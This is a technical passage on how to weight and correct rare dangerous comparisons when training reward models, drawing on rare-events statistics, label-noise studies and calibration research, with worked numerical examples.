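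Wang and colleagues' method can also produce negative weights, which they implement by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. This happened to 5.3% of all pairs with the pooled target and 18.1% with the finer one. A swapped label matters little in a comparison about tone, but swapping a correct label in a dangerous comparison would train the reward model to prefer the dangerous response. Developers who use such a method should set a minimum weight for verified dangerous comparisons before the optimisation starts.

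Dangerous comparisons placed in the target set also can't be used for training. Driss and colleagues compared ways of dividing a limited stock of technical comparisons between the training data and the target set. They got the best results by reserving 250 for the target set and training on the rest, but their smallest stock was about 1,700. The running example has only 200 dangerous comparisons. If 100 go into the target set and the rest into training, the reward model has half as many to learn from, and none are left for an independent test.

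## Avoiding overfitting when a few comparisons count for a lot

Larger weights increase the influence of the 200 dangerous comparisons in the running example, including their accidental features, such as the wording of particular prompts, the habits of a few judges and any wrong labels. Effective sample size measures part of this problem. It is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give about the same statistical precision as the weighted set.

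### Effective sample size

Suppose every comparison contributes an independent value with variance s², such as its loss. An equally weighted average of n such values has variance s²/n, and a weighted average has variance s² × Σw² / (Σw)². The two are equal when

n = (Σw)² / Σw²

With a weight of 50 on each dangerous comparison, the weights sum to 99,800 + 200 × 50 = 109,800, and the squared weights sum to 99,800 + 200 × 2,500 = 599,800. The effective sample size is 109,800² / 599,800, or about 20,100.

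| Weight on each dangerous comparison | Dangerous share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 86,500 |
| 50 | 9.1% | 20,100 |
| 100 | 16.7% | 6,800 |
| 499 | 50% | 800 |

The effective size falls because the average increasingly depends on 200 values. At a weight of 50, they already contribute 83% of its variance.

These figures are averages over the whole data set. Only the parameters that both kinds of comparison affect lose precision.

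Unequal weights among the dangerous comparisons reduce the effective size further. The severity tiers described earlier gave ten weapons comparisons a weight of 10,000 each, and the full dataset then has an effective size of about 45. Related comparisons also reduce it. If the 200 dangerous comparisons came from 40 prompts, with five nearly identical comparisons per prompt, a weight of 50 would give an effective size of about 4,600 instead of 20,100.

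### What statisticians know about rare events

Political scientists face a similar shortage when they study wars. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a data set of 303,814 observations of pairs of countries. The pair was at war in only 1,042 of them (0.34%). Logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, estimates the probability π of war from explanatory variables.

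The precision of the estimates depends on the sum of π(1 − π) over all observations, where π is the probability of war and each term is scaled by the explanatory variables. A pair of countries with a 20% chance of war adds 0.16 to the sum, and a pair with a 0.1% chance adds 0.001. If the variables predict war at all, wars tend to occur where π is higher, so an extra war improves precision much more than an extra case of peace. King and Zeng advise collecting every available war but seldom more than two to five times as many peaceful cases. This can save up to 99% of the variable cost of data collection.

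The same calculation applies to the reward gap. Suppose one parameter sets the gap for all n dangerous comparisons, and 95% of judges prefer the safe response. The standard error of the gap is then 1/√(n × 0.95 × 0.05), or 0.32 for n = 200. The true gap is 2.94, so the estimate will usually lie between 2.3 and 3.6. The ordinary comparisons don't narrow this range, and neither does giving the dangerous ones a weight of 50.

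A program that treats a weight of 50 as 50 separate observations will report a standard error of 0.046, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. King and Zeng found that the usual standard errors were badly wrong in weighted regressions and switched to a formula that accounts for the weights.

Rare events also bias the estimates. Imagine ranking pairs of countries by how tense their relations are. Hundreds of thousands of peaceful cases show very well how tense relations can get without a war. Five wars show poorly how calm relations can be when a war does break out, because the calmest of the five is almost always tenser than the true minimum. The regression therefore sets the boundary too high and underestimates the risk of war. For a simple model, King and Zeng approximate the bias in the constant term as

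(π̄ − 0.5) / (n π̄ (1 − π̄))

where π̄ is the average probability. For rare events this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of events, however many non-events there are. It is −0.0025 with 200 events and −0.05 with ten. The bias can matter in large data sets too. In simulations with 20,000 observations and about 30 events, correcting for it and for uncertainty in the coefficients changed one estimate of relative risk by 53.5%.

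In a model of pairs, neither label is rare, so the bias instead pushes gaps away from zero. With 200 comparisons and 95% agreement, the formula gives an exaggeration of only 0.05. With 20 comparisons at the same agreement rate, there is a 36% chance that every vote favours the safe response, and then no finite gap fits best.

Penalised likelihood deals with both problems. Firth's 1993 version adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix to the log-likelihood. For a single gap, this amounts to adding half a vote to each side. With 20 votes out of 20 for the safe response, the estimated gap becomes log(20.5/0.5), or 3.7, instead of infinity. With 190 out of 200, it falls only from 2.94 to 2.90. When King and Zeng compared Firth's method with their own correction, the two gave almost the same answers, but only Firth's works when the model separates the outcomes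 perfectly.

Statistical Horizons' *logistic regression for rare events* notes that penalised likelihood takes almost no extra computing time and suggests that a case could be made for always using it. That applies to regressions with a few variables, but the determinant is infeasible to compute for a network with billions of parameters. A developer could still apply the method to the final layer alone. The added half votes must carry the same weight as the real ones. If the 20 votes get a weight of 50 and the half votes don't, the gap rises from 3.7 to 7.6.

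King and Zeng's best-known correction has no counterpart for pairs. A researcher who collects equal numbers of wars and peaceful cases gets a constant term that is too high, and corrects it by subtracting

log[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

where τ is the true share of events and ȳ is their share in the sample. For the war data this is about 5.7. For comparisons it is log 1, or zero, because swapping the responses can always make the two labels equally common, a symmetry that Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, also use in a proof.

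### Wrong labels gain the same weight

If ten of the 200 dangerous comparisons have the wrong label, a weight of 50 makes them count as much as 500 wrong labels on ordinary comparisons. The correct labels get the same weight, so the error rate among dangerous comparisons stays at 5%. But once the model has learned the right ranking, each wrong label produces a larger gradient than a correct one.

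Suppose ten of the 200 pairs are labelled wrongly, and the model scores the safe response 4 points higher in every pair. Each correctly labelled pair then has a derivative of 0.018, and each wrongly labelled one has a derivative of 0.982. The 190 correct labels add up to 3.4 and the ten wrong ones to 9.8, so the wrong labels supply 74% of the total. With a weight of 50, each wrong label affects training about as strongly as 410 ordinary comparisons with a gap of 2. A flexible network can fit the ten wrong labels by learning exceptions in which it prefers the dangerous response.

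Tagging mistakes can do even more damage. A tagger that wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary comparisons as dangerous will flag 499 of them. Even if it also finds all 200 dangerous ones, 71% of the comparisons with a weight of 50 will be ordinary.

The share of wrong labels varies greatly between data sets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a program called Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five data sets. It flagged 1.44% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, and 38.97% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Among 200 dangerous comparisons, these rates would give about 3 and 78 wrong labels. The higher figure probably includes many differences of opinion, since a flag shows only that a label looks inconsistent with the rest of the data.

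Experimental results differ on how much harm wrong labels do. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reversing 20% of the labels erased about half of what an image generator had gained from preference training. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with noisy labels kept a safety accuracy of 74% to 90% on RewardBench in every condition except completely random labels. Random errors tend to cancel out across a large training set, but they do so less reliably among 200 comparisons, and errors that stem from a shared misunderstanding don't cancel out at all.

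### Why denoising can remove the dangerous comparisons

Automatic methods for finding wrong labels mostly look for labels that disagree with the predictions of a model trained on the data. A correct label on a rare danger can also disagree with those predictions, especially if equal weighting has left the model ranking dangerous pairs wrongly.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged their reward gaps for each comparison. The average was negative for about 25% of the training data, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher. GPT-4 agreed with the original label in only 16.4% of the 500 validation comparisons with the lowest averages, compared with 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. Reversing the labels with the lowest averages,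 as the paper proposes, should therefore correct many more errors than it creates.

That is an average over common comparisons. All ten models learned from the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. If all ten give the higher score to an agent that wipes the database without checking, the cleaning method will reverse the correct label, and a weight of 50 will then multiply that error.

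Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, discards examples instead. It matches labelled examples with the model's predictions and gives each match a penalty, which is the distance between the two texts' embeddings plus the disagreement between label and prediction. It matches only a set share of the data and leaves out the examples with the highest penalties. If the share is 95%, it drops the equivalent of 5,000 comparisons out of 100,000. A dangerous example that the model scores wrongly has a high penalty and few close neighbours to match with, so it is likely to be dropped. Average accuracy could rise even if the method dropped all 200 dangerous comparisons.

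Zhang and colleagues reduce the weight of suspicious comparisons without removing them. They weight each comparison by 1/(1 + k × u), where k is a constant and u is large when successive versions of the model contradict the label or fluctuate. This applies both to annotation errors and to what they call "valid but niche preferences". In one of their examples, 18 of 25 people preferred one picture and 7 preferred the other. Suppressing the seven may be acceptable when judging which picture looks better, but much less so in a comparison where the seven are the only ones who noticed that a command would run on a production system.

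*PORT* (2026) lists other methods of this kind, including filtering out pairs whose reward gap falls below a threshold and limiting the influence of outliers. It also warns that filtering may discard a whole pair when only some of its tokens (the word fragments a model reads) are at fault.

Better detection can't fully resolve this conflict. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that the main obstacle to accurate models is too little data on rare and atypical cases, not noisy labels. *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (2022) explains that, according to this theory, an example from a subpopulation with a frequency below 1/n, in a training set of n examples, is statistically indistinguishable from a mislabelled one. In the running example, this applies to any hazard with an expected count below one. A model has to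 memorise such cases to do well on them, so it will memorise errors too.

Telling the two apart requires information from outside the data set, usually from an expert. A developer can run the denoising method on only the 99,800 ordinary comparisons and exempt the dangerous ones. If the developer does run it on the dangerous ones, an expert should recheck any it flags before anyone removes or relabels them.

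### Getting more out of the comparisons at hand

When there are only 200 comparisons, having five experts relabel each one takes 1,000 judgments, just 1% of the number needed to label the whole data set once. If each expert is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, one expert will leave about 20 wrong labels, a majority of three about 6, and a majority of five about 2. In practice, the gain from adding experts will be smaller, because experts who work from the same unclear instructions make the same mistakes. The experts also need the context, such as which database the agent is connected to.

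Regularisation and early stopping prevent the network from memorising each of the 200 pairs but, as explained earlier, they also weaken the fit to rare comparisons most. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) makes the same point about any technique that limits memorisation. This is a reason to relabel first, because the developer can use a weaker penalty once the labels are reliable.

Large reward gaps on the training pairs are a poor sign of success. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split 20,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF into two halves, using the mutual information between prompt and response as a measure of how well the language model understood each response. The two responses in a pair had similar values in the balanced half and very different values in the imbalanced half. Training on the imbalanced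 half produced larger gaps on the training data but worse behaviour. For one model, training on the balanced half gave a score 4% higher on XSTest. These experiments trained the policy directly with DPO, but a reward model can also fit safety pairs by relying on superficial features. Held-out dangerous comparisons from new prompts are the only reliable check.

Capping the weights limits both the loss of effective sample size and the damage from a wrong label. In the running example, raising the cap from 50 to 100 increases the dangerous comparisons' share of the total weight from 9% to 17%, but it also cuts the effective sample size by two thirds and doubles the influence of any wrong label among them. No theory establishes how small an effective sample size is too small, but a developer can calculate it for several caps and stop raising the cap when held-out loss on dangerous comparisons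 no longer improves.

An ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately, shows which scores depend on chance. But ten models that differ only in the order of their data all learn from the same 200 comparisons, so their agreement is weak evidence that 200 were enough. Leaving a different tenth of the dangerous prompts out of each model's training data is more informative. Every dangerous comparison then gets a score from a model that wasn't trained on it, and experts can review the ones scored incorrectly. This takes ten training runs, which may be feasible with a smaller network.

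### Finding more dangerous comparisons

None of these remedies adds new cases, and ordinary sampling adds them very slowly. If a model gives a dangerous response once in 10,000 answers, finding 200 takes about 2 million answers. If testers can write prompts that elicit one 5% of the time, it takes about 4,000. This deliberate search for bad behaviour, called red-teaming, is how Anthropic's crowdworkers produced the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons mentioned earlier. Testers find the kinds of failure they think of, so their prompts may be quite different from the situations in which an agent does damage by accident.

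Records of real use can fill part of that gap. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, studied accidents of simulated machines in data where safe cases outnumbered critical ones by more than 10,000 to 1. They first trained a ranking model, using the same logistic loss as reward models, to discard the obviously safe cases, and then trained a classifier on the rest. A developer could likewise rank logged responses by a rough harm score and send the top few thousand to experts. The score should depend on what the responses contain and never on which one a judge preferred, for the reasons given in the discussion of selection by outcome.

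Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, red-team the reward model rather than the policy, which is the usual target. Their method, REFORM, trains a second language model on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, REFORM takes this model's most probable next tokens and chooses one that the reward model scores highly, while keeping the text fluent. This produces bad responses with high scores, and the opposite procedure produces good responses with low scores. REFORM then puts the misranked responses into new training pairs with the correct labels and trains a new reward model on the old and new data together.

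Pathmanathan and Huang built variants of only 5% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, another safety data set. The new reward models were on average more robust to padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words in test responses, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Accuracy on unchanged test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs per data set, differences of this size could be due to chance.

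REFORM needs some changes before it suits rare dangers. It starts from the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, which the model already ranks correctly and confidently, and these might include few dangerous pairs or none. A developer could start from the 200 dangerous pairs instead. REFORM's search was also no better than simpler methods at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the more dangerous kind of error. It also assumes that whatever the second model writes is bad, so experts should check the pairs before they get a large weight.

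Changing how responses are sampled can make each label more useful. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the best one, which is then paired with a random one of the others or with the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show for a simplified version that the reward gap between two responses grows roughly as

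N × log( F(A) / F(B) )

where F is the share of the model's responses that are no better than the given one. A larger N therefore makes pairs easier to tell apart. It also concentrates the data on fewer kinds of pair, so the middle of the quality range gets less coverage.

In their experiment with real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. They conclude that a larger N suits projects where labels are scarce. Whether this saves work depends on how people judge. A person may be able to pick the best of 16 pictures at a glance, but finding the best of 16 long answers by knockout takes 15 comparisons.

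The choice of rejected response also affects how many pairs contain a dangerous response. Suppose 1% of responses to red-team prompts are dangerous. If we sample two responses per prompt, about 2% of pairs contain a dangerous one. If we sample 16 and use the worst as the rejected response, about 15% do, compared with only about 1% if we pick the rejected response at random.

Pukdee and colleagues also recommend including responses that are flawed but not dangerous. The reward model learns a larger gap between a safe response and a harmful one when more responses fall between them in quality. On PKU-SafeRLHF, sampling more responses from the lower part of the quality range improved test accuracy most clearly, and sampling more from the top reduced it substantially. An earlier version of a model may therefore be a better source of safety comparisons than one that has already learned to answer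 well.

### When a new comparison is worth more than a larger weight

Adding dangerous comparisons to the data can replace giving each one a large weight. The table keeps the dangerous comparisons' total weight at 10,000 and the number of ordinary comparisons at 99,800. The last column is the standard error of a single gap with 95% agreement.

| Dangerous comparisons | Weight on each | Effective sample size | Standard error of the gap |
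|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 20,100 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 60,300 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 80,500 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 109,800 | 0.05 |

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result for a fixed model. For a given total number of examples, the estimate of the weighted loss is most precise when each example's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of losses in its group. If a group's examples have more weight than that, collecting more of them and weighting each one less gives the same expected value with lower variance. For example, if losses on dangerous comparisons have twice the standard deviation of losses on ordinary ones, each dangerous comparison should count half as much as an ordinary one, and the developer should collect more of them.

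They also model how the error on a group falls as data accumulate:

error ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the total, and the other symbols are constants to estimate. For illustration, if p = q = 0.5 and σ = τ = 1, then with 200 dangerous comparisons out of 100,000, the first term is 0.071 and the second is 0.003. Adding 200 dangerous comparisons would lower the first term by 0.021, while adding 100,000 ordinary ones would lower the second by only 0.001. Weighting the examples changes neither n_g nor n. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, upweighting small groups could help, but less than having the right mix of data from the start.

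Adding training examples from a group doesn't always improve a model's accuracy on that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers on data in which one group's share ranged from 0 to 100%. For chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether or not the training data included any. For images of skin lesions, accuracy on one source of images was almost 10% lower if the training data included none from that source. The distance between groups in the model's internal representations, comparing examples with the same label, predicted how much a group's share mattered better than the group's rarity in the original data or the model's initial accuracy on it, neither of which was a consistent predictor.

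By that measure, dangerous comparisons probably do need their own examples. Ordinary labels often favour the response that complies in full, while labels on dangerous comparisons favour the one that holds back, so the preferred responses look different. The difference may be smaller for coding agents, because checking before acting is good practice even when little is at stake. The reward model could then learn part of what it needs for dangerous comparisons from ordinary ones that reward careful work.

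Increasing the weight costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to try that first. If going from 100 to 200 dangerous comparisons lowers the held-out loss in the diagnostic runs and doubling the weight doesn't, the money should go into new comparisons.

### What synthetic comparisons may fail to teach

Language models can write and label dangerous comparisons in large numbers. Li and colleagues had a language model rate pairs of responses on the five most relevant of 100 safety rules, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting labels. In January 2025, the reward model had the highest safety score on RewardBench, ahead of much larger models. Synthetic labels can therefore teach the kinds of safety judgment measured by a standard test.

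Comparisons that cover new situations add much more information than rewordings of existing ones, so the total number of comparisons can be misleading. Suppose a developer has a model write ten versions of each of 200 dangerous comparisons, and the versions of one original have a correlation of 0.8. The resulting 2,000 comparisons are worth 2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 244 independent ones.

The reward model can also overfit to style if one model writes all the dangerous responses and another writes the safe ones. It can learn to tell the two models' writing apart, and will then do well on held-out synthetic pairs and fail on real ones. To prevent this, the same model should write both responses, and the data should include matching harmless cases, such as the same destructive command on a disposable test copy, where carrying it out is the right answer.

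A model that has learned to refuse may also produce weak imitations of the worst responses. A vague or wrong recipe for a nerve agent is easy to tell from a refusal, but the reward model needs to recognise a recipe that would work. Synthetic records of AI agents' actions have a similar weakness when they make the danger obvious, such as by naming the database "production". In a real incident, that information may be only in a configuration file that the agent never opened, and training on such records doesn't teach the reward model to prefer an agent that checks.

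## Weighting in training or correcting the scores afterwards

A label-dependent weight of 20 adds 3.0 to the ideal gap between a safe response and a dangerous one. A developer can instead train on the unweighted votes and add the 3.0 afterwards. Both methods would produce the same reward model if the network could fit every gap and training always reached the minimum of its loss. In practice, the model may learn less with the weight, and the weight also shifts its predictions away from what judges prefer.

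### Calibration of a reward model

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the votes. Among all comparisons in which it gives the first response an 80% chance, the first response should win about 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | observed frequency in bin b − average prediction in bin b |

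where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the total. Since the order of the two responses is arbitrary, *RewardUQ* counts every test pair both ways round. It reports errors below 0.1 on RewardBench for reward models built on two sizes of Qwen3. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a wider range on the same test, from 26.7% for a baseline model to 5.2% for the best one, but it first groups the scores into three tiers of quality, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

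In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between reward models' accuracy and their calibration on RewardBench 2. The correlation was among the strongest in the safety category and weakest in mathematics and exact instruction-following, perhaps because a small mistake there makes the whole answer wrong. Calibration alone proves little, however, because a model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if each pair is counted in both orders.

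The overall calibration error also hides errors on the dangerous comparisons. If the predictions for all 200 in the running example were off by 40 percentage points, it would change by at most 0.0008. A developer therefore has to calculate calibration error separately for the dangerous comparisons. It is better to list the safe response first every time, because counting each comparison in both orders makes the average prediction and the average outcome exactly 50%, which conceals any general tilt towards safe responses. With the safe response listed first, if 95% of 200 held-out votes favour it and the model predicts 99.7% on average, the difference is about three standard errors.

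### When calibration matters

A system that only picks the best of several responses to one prompt just needs scores in the right order. Calibration matters when a developer adds other rewards to the score. Suppose a coding agent gets 2 extra points for passing automatic tests. A careless repair passes them, but a careful response that stops to ask for confirmation does not. If 80% of judges prefer the careful response, a calibrated gap is 1.4 in its favour, so the careless repair wins by 0.6 after the bonus. With an overconfident model that doubles every gap, the careful response would win by 0.8, and with a label-dependent weight of 20, it would win by 2.4. The developer can't choose a sensible bonus without knowing which of these scales the scores are on.

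The scale also affects policy training. The optimal policy depends on the gap divided by β, so doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. The zero point can differ between prompts, so a threshold such as "block every response that scores below −2" can also be stricter for some prompts than for others. A threshold on the gap between a response and a standard refusal to the same prompt avoids this. If the model is calibrated, a gap of −3.0 means that about 5% of judges would choose the response over the refusal.

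How much miscalibration harms the finished language model is an open question, which Thies and colleagues leave to future work.

### How weights inflate predictions

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays and weighted the pneumonia cases 1, 9 or 99 times as heavily as the others. Only the unweighted network was calibrated. The errors of the other two followed a formula so closely that inverting it restored calibration:

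corrected probability = (1 − b) a / (b + (1 − 2b) a)

Here a is the network's prediction and b is the weight on pneumonia as a share of the two weights, so b is 0.99 for a ratio of 99 to 1. A prediction of 50% then becomes 1%. The formula subtracts log 99, or 4.6, from the log-odds of every prediction. This is the log w rule for reward gaps in reverse. The fit may be worse for a single reward model, because the researchers averaged the predictions of several networks, which reduces overconfidence.

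Clinical statisticians have found the same inflation with other ways of correcting imbalance. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) compared logistic regressions trained on the original data with ones trained on data balanced by discarding common cases, duplicating rare ones or interpolating new rare ones. Balancing acts like weighting each event by the ratio of non-events to events, so the log w rule predicts how much the log-odds will rise. The calibration intercept, which is the constant one must add to the predicted log-odds to fit new data, measures the actual rise.

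| Share of events | Rise predicted by log w | Median calibration intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | 2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | 4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

These figures come from simulations with 2,000 runs per scenario. Balancing never improved the median ability to tell events from non-events, and discarding common cases often reduced it.

In a case study, van den Goorbergh and colleagues predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using training data in which 19% were. With the usual 50% threshold, the model trained on the original data identified 31% of the malignant tumours. Balancing the data raised this to about 70% but distorted the predicted probabilities. Lowering the threshold to 19% achieved a similar increase without changing the probabilities. With the models trained on balanced data, treating every patient whose predicted risk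 exceeded 30% would have been worse than treating nobody.

Refitting the constant after training removed nearly all of the inflation in the simulations. The study covers only logistic regression, where weighting can improve little. Later clinical work reviewed in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* found that resampling could improve discrimination for some machine learning methods, though they often then over-predicted risk.

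### Weights that depend on both kind and label

Some weighting schemes shift predictions without anyone intending it. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a common fairness method that gives each example the weight

w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

In the weighted data, the outcome is equally common in every group. This reweighting was tested in 3,000 simulations of several situations. In one, a minority made up 20% of the population, and the outcome actually occurred in 13.5% of its members, against 10% of everyone else. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that a logistic regression missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed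 by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the pattern held for all six types of classifier.

The explanation is a shift in log-odds again. The method moves each group's predictions towards the overall rate by

logit P(outcome) − logit P(outcome given group)

where logit p is log(p/(1 − p)). The overall rate lies closest to that of the largest group, so a small group with an unusual rate moves furthest.

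In the earlier example, 20% of votes favour holding back in the 1,000 ordinary comparisons and 95% do in the 200 dangerous ones. A developer might worry that the reward model will learn to favour refusals on certain topics, and weight the data so that holding back wins equally often in both kinds. Because dangerous comparisons are a small group, the overall rate is only 32.5%, and matching it moves the ideal gap on dangerous comparisons by 3.7, from 2.94 in favour of holding back to 0.73 in favour of complying. The crude model, which couldn't detect danger, ended up with the same gap under equal weighting, so this scheme would teach a capable model to ignore danger that it could detect.

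Ionescu and colleagues used accurate labels. If a group's cases are under-recorded, as postpartum depression may be among women who are screened less often, the same shift can correct an error. A developer who balances labels within each kind of comparison should therefore have evidence that the votes in that kind are wrong.

### Training with 99:1 weights or adjusting afterwards

The experiments so far show that weights distort probabilities, which a developer could undo. Autor and colleagues asked whether weights also affect what a network learns. They assumed that missing one particular class was 99 times as costly as missing any other, and trained two versions of each classifier. One used the 99:1 weights in its loss. The other used no weights, and the researchers adjusted its predictions afterwards with

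adjusted probability of class y = w_y q_y / Σ w_k q_k

where q_k is the network's probability for class k and w_k the weight of that class. A 2% chance of pneumonia, for example, becomes 67%. They then judged both versions by the weighted loss on test images, the very quantity that weighted training minimises.

| Heavily weighted class | Share of images | Loss with weighted training | Loss with later adjustment | Reduction |
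|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Infiltration | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats in CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees in CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

The figures are averages over five training runs. The first four rows use chest X-rays and a convolutional network, and the last two use standard collections of small photographs and a vision transformer. In every row except infiltration, the worst run with scores adjusted after training did better than the best run with weighted training. Adjustment also did better, by 3.7%, when the X-ray weights were inversely proportional to each disease's frequency.

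The 27% for cats is a large share of a very small loss, and it hardly changed the decisions. A score that counts correct final classifications by their weight rose from 0.988 to 0.989. The score rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and stayed the same for cardiomegaly and infiltration. Each figure comes from the point in training that did best on the test images, which inflates the results for both methods.

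Ignoring the costs was worse than either method. In the pneumonia task, unweighted training with no adjustment did clearly worse than weighted training. The results therefore support accounting for costs after training, but not ignoring them.

### Why heavy weights may weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain the results by splitting a classifier's task into two parts: learning how likely each class is, and choosing a prediction given that probability and how bad each error is. Weighting the training loss rewards the right choice. But if predicting "pneumonia" nearly always gives the lowest expected loss, learning more about the image reduces that loss only a little.

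If a two-class classifier weights pneumonia images 99 times as heavily as other images, its best prediction for an image with a 50% chance of showing pneumonia is 99%. If further training lets the network tell apart images with a 20% chance and images with an 80% chance, the best predictions change only slightly, to 96% and 99.7%. With weights scaled to average 1, learning this distinction lowers the expected loss by 0.008, compared with 0.193 without weights, so the incentive to learn it is about one twenty-third as strong.

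This doesn't hold near a probability of 1%, where learning to separate a 0.2% chance from a 1.8% chance lowers the weighted loss by 0.0041 and the unweighted loss by 0.0037. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weights can strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities. Only 0.3% of the X-rays carried the pneumonia label, so many of the network's probabilities must have been in this range. The two-class version of the theory therefore doesn't clearly predict the result for pneumonia.

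Sampling noise is another plausible cause. The training set had about 64,000 X-rays, of which roughly 190 showed pneumonia, almost as many as the dangerous comparisons in the running example. Giving each of those 190 a weight of 99 reduces the effective sample size to about 3,500. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because, if it were right, unweighted training would do better even without adjustment. That objection isn't decisive, since noisy estimates and the need to allow for costs can both contribute.

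Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) suggest a more mundane mechanism in *Modeling Machine Learning*. Many training programs lower the learning rate or stop when the loss no longer improves, so changing the loss changes how long the network keeps learning. The X-ray networks of Autor and colleagues used such a rule. Their validation data had fewer than 30 pneumonia cases, so the weighted loss that triggered the rule must have been erratic. However, the photograph classifiers used a fixed schedule, so this mechanism can't explain the results on cats and maple trees.

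### What carries over to reward models

A label-dependent weight on dangerous comparisons corresponds to a class weight, with "the safe response wins" as the class. A comparison has only two labels, which suggests a small effect, since Autor and colleagues describe the effect in the two-class pneumonia task as economically small. But the effect could be larger here because the weight moves predictions toward an extreme. Pneumonia is rare, so weighting it moves most predictions away from zero. The safe response usually wins already, so weighting its votes pushes predictions from 75% to 98%, or from 95% to 99.7%, where learning more hardly changes the loss.

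Suppose the network could learn to separate pairs with 75% support for the safe response into pairs with 55% and pairs with 95%. This would lower the loss by 0.119 per pair without weights, and by 0.153 with a weight of 20 on safe votes and 1 on the others. The reduction is only 1.3 times as large, although each safe vote counts 20 times as much.

If the weight instead applies to every dangerous comparison, whichever response won, the best prediction stays at 75%, and learning the distinction is worth 20 times as much as before, or 2.4. The argument about choosing and learning is no reason to avoid this kind of weight. Its drawbacks are a smaller effective sample size and a worse fit to other comparisons, as described earlier.

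Correcting the scores afterwards can't replace weighting in training, because a correction works only if the network has learned to tell the cases apart. If a reward model can't distinguish a command that wipes a database from one that repairs it, adding a constant to the gaps between its scores won't help.

None of these experiments involved a reward model. The X-ray networks were trained for 40 passes over the data, although they did best within the first ten. A reward model is typically trained for one pass, and it starts from a language model that has already learned a good deal about dangerous behaviour. The evidence justifies running both versions, and perhaps a mild preference for correcting the scores afterwards, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be.

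### Subtracting log w from dangerous responses

To correct the scores afterwards, a developer needs a detector that recognises dangerous responses, which could be a classifier or a separate cost model. Write D(x, y) = 1 if the detector flags response y to prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The corrected score is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − log w × D(x, y)

If y is safe and z is dangerous, the corrected gap is

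r′(x, y) − r′(x, z) = r(x, y) − r(x, z) + log w

A label-dependent weight of w is meant to produce this gap. If the detector flags both responses or neither, the subtraction cancels out, and a label-dependent weight doesn't change the ideal gap either.

Only the cost weight belongs in w, because how often a dilemma comes up doesn't affect which response to it is better. The correction also handles severity tiers easily. For the cost weights of 5, 50 and 10,000 used earlier, it subtracts 1.6, 3.9 and 9.2. Weighting by those tiers in training cuts the effective sample size to about 45, whereas the subtraction doesn't reduce precision. It still affects the policy just as strongly. With β = 0.5, subtracting 9.2 divides the odds of a response by 100 million.

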